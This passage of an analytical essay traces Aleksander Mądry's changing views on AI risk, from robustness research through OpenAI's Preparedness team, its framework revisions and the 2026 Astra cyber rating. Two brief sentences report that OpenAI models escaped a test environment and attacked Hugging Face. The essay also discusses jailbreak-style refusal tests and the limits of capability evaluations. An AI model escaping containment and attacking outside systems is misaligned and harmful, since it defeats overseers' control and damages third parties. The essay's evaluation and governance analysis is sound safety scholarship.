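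The experiment also revealed a gap in the framework. A model reaches Medium for CBRN threats when it gives experts "meaningfully improved assistance". The researchers measured an improvement of 0.88 points for experts but could not say whether it was meaningful, and they called for more research on where to set the threshold.

### The July 2024 reassignment and what followed

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry out of the Preparedness team. The Information, which first reported the move, said the company had told staff he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", working on how models reason. A person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent. Altman wrote on X that Mądry was starting a "very important research project" and that two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, would take over the team, according to Reuters'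 *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). OpenAI told CNBC that Mądry would still do core safety work.

Less than a week after the move, Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety at OpenAI. The timing attracted attention, but these reports don't show that the letter was connected to Mądry's move or that he had changed his mind about catastrophic risk. Candela later stepped down as well, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

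OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a Capabilities Report now assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report assesses whether the protections work. The advisory group reviews both, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation to the leadership. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but promised to do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

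In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts. In both, senior staff divide the work by subject, and OpenAI added that the research leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The dispute is over whether this still amounts to a team. OpenAI listed the subjects as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI that improves itself, but did not include persuasion, the first risk on Mądry's list in 2023.

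On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability, the top of its scale, in a forthcoming model called Astra. The company had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first Critical one the company had given any model.

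Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that let it run commands on the browser's host computer. It had also gained full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account. In 2023, a model met the definition of Critical if it could exploit flaws "across all software projects" or devise and carry out new attacks given only a goal. The first condition now requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet. The second is almost unchanged.

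OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added systems that look for misuse and can stop the model if it does something unauthorised. It also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first.

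The 2023 rules would have required a post-mitigation score of Medium or below before release. OpenAI published no such score for Astra and instead concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a judgement that outsiders cannot check against a fixed level.

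## Near-term harms and frontier risks, late 2023 to 2026

OpenAI already had two safety teams when it set up Preparedness, so at the FAR.AI event in December 2023 Mądry had to explain what a third was for. He described safety as a spectrum. At one end he put bad people exploiting OpenAI's own systems, which the Safety Systems team worked on. At the other end he put "bad AIs doing bad things to people", which the Superalignment team worked on. Preparedness would cover the rest, "bad people doing bad things with AI".

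Safety Systems and Preparedness seem to have differed mostly in the time frame they worked on. Safety Systems had to stop people from abusing OpenAI's products, while Preparedness would study how the harm that bad actors can do with AI changes as models improve. For example, Safety Systems would have to respond if a fraudster got ChatGPT to write phishing emails, and Preparedness would have to work out whether next year's model could hack into a bank by itself. Their work overlapped, since Mądry also wanted Preparedness to measure the risk from current models.

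Three days earlier, in his statement to the Senate forum, Mądry had used the word "spectrum" differently, for a range "from the more near-term risks to the longer-term ones". That spectrum orders risks by when they arrive, while the one at FAR.AI orders them by who does the harm. The biased hiring tool that Mądry had described to Congress in March is a near-term risk, but it does not fit on the FAR.AI spectrum because nobody is misusing the tool and the AI has not turned on anyone. The same is true of errors caused by distribution shift.

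This gap is odd, given that Mądry had spent years studying unintended failures. But he was explaining which team did what in a few sentences of a short talk, so it would be unfair to treat the scheme as his whole theory of risk.

Model autonomy doesn't fit the scheme either, although Preparedness tracked it. Under the scheme, a model that copies itself on a criminal's orders is a matter for Preparedness, but one that does so without instruction is a matter for Superalignment. Mądry did not say in the talk why his team tracked autonomy. One plausible reason is that a capability evaluation measures whether the model can copy itself, with or without instruction, so the team that ran the other capability evaluations could run this one too.

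### How today's harms bear on later ones

At FAR.AI, Mądry said that safety was "not only existential risks", and explained in his next sentence that he meant "anything that is merely catastrophic". He was widening the subject from the end of humanity to lesser disasters, which are still far more serious than a chatbot's wrong answers. Out of context, his first remark could be read as bringing everyday harms such as bias into the discussion.

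Mądry wrote in his Senate statement that work on catastrophic risk was "just one piece" of OpenAI's approach to safety, and that the company was also working on everyday harms such as bias, misuse and hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact. Iterative deployment connects the two kinds of work. According to the statement, OpenAI learns about safety from the risks and misuse it observes, and uses what it learns to build protections against emerging risks. On this view, even a small fraud can show the company how criminals use a model and which safeguards they get round, before a later model can do more damage.

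Mądry gave his clearest account of how near-term harms relate to frontier risks in spring 2024, in an interview Forbes recorded at a business summit. He called AI "an accelerant of certain already known risks" and said there would also be new ones. Several of the dangers his team tracked look like faster or larger versions of harms he had warned Congress about in 2023. His testimony covered phishing, an early form of the cybersecurity risk, and the fake online "friend," an early form of the persuasion risk. It included no early form of model autonomy, which presumably counts as new.

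He also said that people at OpenAI could see only half a year, or at most a year, into the future. Over so short a period there is little difference between near-term and frontier risk, since an ability the team forecasts one spring may be in a product by the next.

Mądry said his team concentrated on new catastrophic risks, and that government was responsible for many of the wider questions, such as what AI would do to the labour market. He said OpenAI had chosen the word "preparedness" partly because, besides addressing the dangers, the company had to make sure that the benefits arrived. In the abstract for *AI Preparedness*, a seminar at Princeton University on 26 March 2024, he had likewise asked how people could take full advantage of AI's opportunities while reducing its risks.

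### What stayed on the list and what left it

| Hazard | Robustness work, 2017 to 2022 | Testimony, March 2023 | Statements, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and bias | Errors on altered or unfamiliar inputs | Both | Both, as other work at OpenAI |
| Misuse | Fooling, copying or tampering with a model | Fake media, harassment, phishing | Persuasion, cyberattacks, CBRN threats |
| AI acting on its own | Not a theme | "Not too worried" about a Terminator-style scenario | Model autonomy |
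| Shared failures | Attacks that work on several models | One base model's flaw in many products | Not raised |
| Unclear liability | Not a theme | A main theme | Not raised |
| Concentrated power | Not a theme | Control of the AI supply chain | Not raised |

Mądry discussed misuse in every period, though the attacker he imagined became more dangerous each time. He also continued to insist on measurement and to want early action. In March 2023 he had worried that Washington would move too slowly. At FAR.AI he wanted OpenAI to hold "safety drills" so that staff would know what to do before an emergency happened.

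It is harder to see why shared failures dropped out. A market crash could easily do enough damage to meet OpenAI's definition of catastrophic risk, and in March Mądry had imagined financial firms trading in step because they relied on the same language model. But a capability evaluation covers one model at a time. The model in this example might have no dangerous ability, and each firm might be using it sensibly. The danger comes from how many firms depend on it, which testing the model alone can't reveal. At FAR.AI, Mądry said that people were building OpenAI's models into other systems and that this made things "more complicated", but he didn't describe how such systems might fail together.

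He offered only a partial substitute for an answer on liability. He told the FAR.AI audience that outside audits were partly for public accountability, and that OpenAI planned to publish some version of the monthly risk reports his team wrote for the company's leadership. Such reports could help a court or regulator establish what OpenAI knew about a model, but not decide who should pay when a product built by four companies harms someone.

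The question of concentrated power came up again at the 2024 summit, when an interviewer relayed a colleague's argument that centralisation eventually creates the potential for catastrophic failure, and asked whether decentralisation might make things more stable. Mądry called it "quite nuanced" and said that progress in AI takes a great deal of computing power and focus, which brings centralisation. He then asked what would follow if OpenAI succeeded: "Should we be all powerful? Probably not". He described OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a non-profit board controlled the business, as one way of trying to deal with this, and conceded that the company should probably think about it more.

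Mądry still recognised the problem a year after his testimony, but his remedy had changed. He had told Congress not to leave AI to big technology companies, and now he was pointing to the way one such company had organised itself.

### Why the list changed

Mądry may have become more worried. In March 2023 he had played down the Terminator scenario. At the 2024 summit he said he thought there would be "something catastrophic that AI will do in the future", and that he was working hard to prevent it. Taken literally, this is a gloomier forecast than anything he told Congress. But he was answering a question about groupthink and arguing that the catastrophe would probably be something nobody had feared, so he may have meant only that a disaster, if it came, would be a surprise. In the same interview he said that being scared was not at the core of what OpenAI was about. He had also told Congress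 earlier that he was "really worried" about automated warfare, so he was already thinking about catastrophe before 2024.

His job is a simpler explanation. In December 2023 he was OpenAI's head of Preparedness, and he told the Senate that his statement had "a specific focus" on catastrophic risk. In much of the statement he spoke for the company. He wrote, for instance, that "OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which repeats a line from its charter.

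The timing of his statements supports this explanation. Mądry was already working at OpenAI when he testified to the Senate in June 2023, but he spoke for himself and concentrated on damage to democracy. He began to emphasize catastrophic risk after he took charge of Preparedness, so the change seems to have had more to do with his assignment than his employer. He later returned to the older subject. The 2025 paper on AI supply chains, which he wrote with five others, repeats much of what he had told Congress, including the possibility of concentrated market power. He may not have written those passages, but he put his name to them while he was still at OpenAI, so he probably still thought the subject was important.

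Mądry would hardly have accepted a job measuring catastrophic risk if he had thought the risk was a fantasy, so he probably considered it a real possibility before he started.

It is also possible that Mądry went on doing much the same thing with stronger models. A robustness researcher looks for the small change to an image that does the most damage to a classifier's answer. An evaluation team looks for whatever brings out the most dangerous performance a model is capable of. In the notation of the 2017 paper on adversarial training, the team would like to know

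D = max over m in M of s(m)

Here M is the set of all ways to prompt the model, train it further or give it tools, and s(m) is the model's score on a dangerous task when testers use method m. Testers can't try everything in M, so the highest score they find may be lower than D. Apart from chance variation, it can't be higher. As in robustness tests, an incomplete search can therefore make the model look safer than it is.

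Mądry recognized this, saying at the summit that his team should feel its greatest responsibility when it found nothing troubling. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous ability, and the team's tests detect the ability 80% of the time when it is present and never raise a false alarm. Of every 1,000 such models, 100 have the ability, and 20 of those pass the tests along with the 900 that lack it. A model that passes therefore still has a 20 in 920 chance, or about 2%, of having the ability. If the team never thought to test for it, the chance remains 10%, however many other tests the model has passed.

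Asked to compare AI with a car, Mądry said that anyone with some engineering background could eventually understand how a car works, but that large language models were too complex for this. A person can follow every addition and multiplication inside a model and still not know what it is doing. He said explainability held "a bit of a false promise", because some methods produce a satisfying explanation that isn't the real one. He connected this to his own earlier finding that models often solve a task in a very different way from people. If nobody can learn what a model will do by looking inside it, testing its behaviour becomes much more important.

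This explanation has two difficulties. First, robustness tests look for failure at a useful task, which usually becomes rarer as models improve, while capability evaluations look for success at a harmful task, which usually becomes more common. Second, a testing method doesn't determine what gets tested. Mądry could have applied the same worst-case thinking to biased hiring tools. When an interviewer asked how his work on shifts in data related to AI risk in general, he said that his specific research might not apply directly, but that it had taught him to think about the technology in a structured way and to hold very technical conversations with the people building it.

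Mądry's job best explains why his focus changed, and his training helps explain how he approached the new subject. He may also have become more worried about catastrophe, but the supply-chain paper suggests that he kept his earlier worries.

### Economics, and a return to OpenAI

Mądry stayed at OpenAI for almost two years after it moved him to research on reasoning in July 2024. In May 2026 he announced that he was leaving to start a venture on the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a brief summary of a report in The Verge. The summary dates his move to reasoning to "last summer", but Reuters had reported it in July 2024.

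The new subject was close to his earlier work. His warnings to Congress about base models had been largely about markets, he had written about AI deployment with the economist Luis Videgaray, and at the 2024 summit he had said government needed to think about the labour market. "Economic implications" could cover any of these, so the phrase alone does not show that he had returned to the subject of concentrated power.

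In October the Argentine newspaper La Nación reported in *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026) that Mądry, who had resigned in May, was returning to OpenAI to work with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The headline's phrase "ante la creciente preocupación", referring to the advance of AI, can mean either "amid growing concern" or "in response to growing concern", so it is unclear from the wording whether concern was Mądry's reason for returning. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier, but the timing does not establish a connection.

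Pachocki had made his own concerns public in September, when he said that AI laboratories may need to slow down as AI automates more of their research and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, 2026). In *An Alien Mind* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Pachocki expects AI to begin improving itself within a few years and believes nobody is prepared for the consequences. By Mowshowitz's account, Pachocki also says that OpenAI will hold back from building larger systems when it needs to, but that one company cannot solve the problem alone and that enforcing formal safety standards will take international coordination.

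These are mostly worries about AI systems that people can no longer supervise, which Mądry had assigned to Superalignment in 2023. If he now works on them, he has moved further from his focus at Preparedness on misuse by criminals and propagandists. Working with Pachocki does not show that he shares Pachocki's forecast, just as leading Preparedness did not show that he expected a catastrophe.
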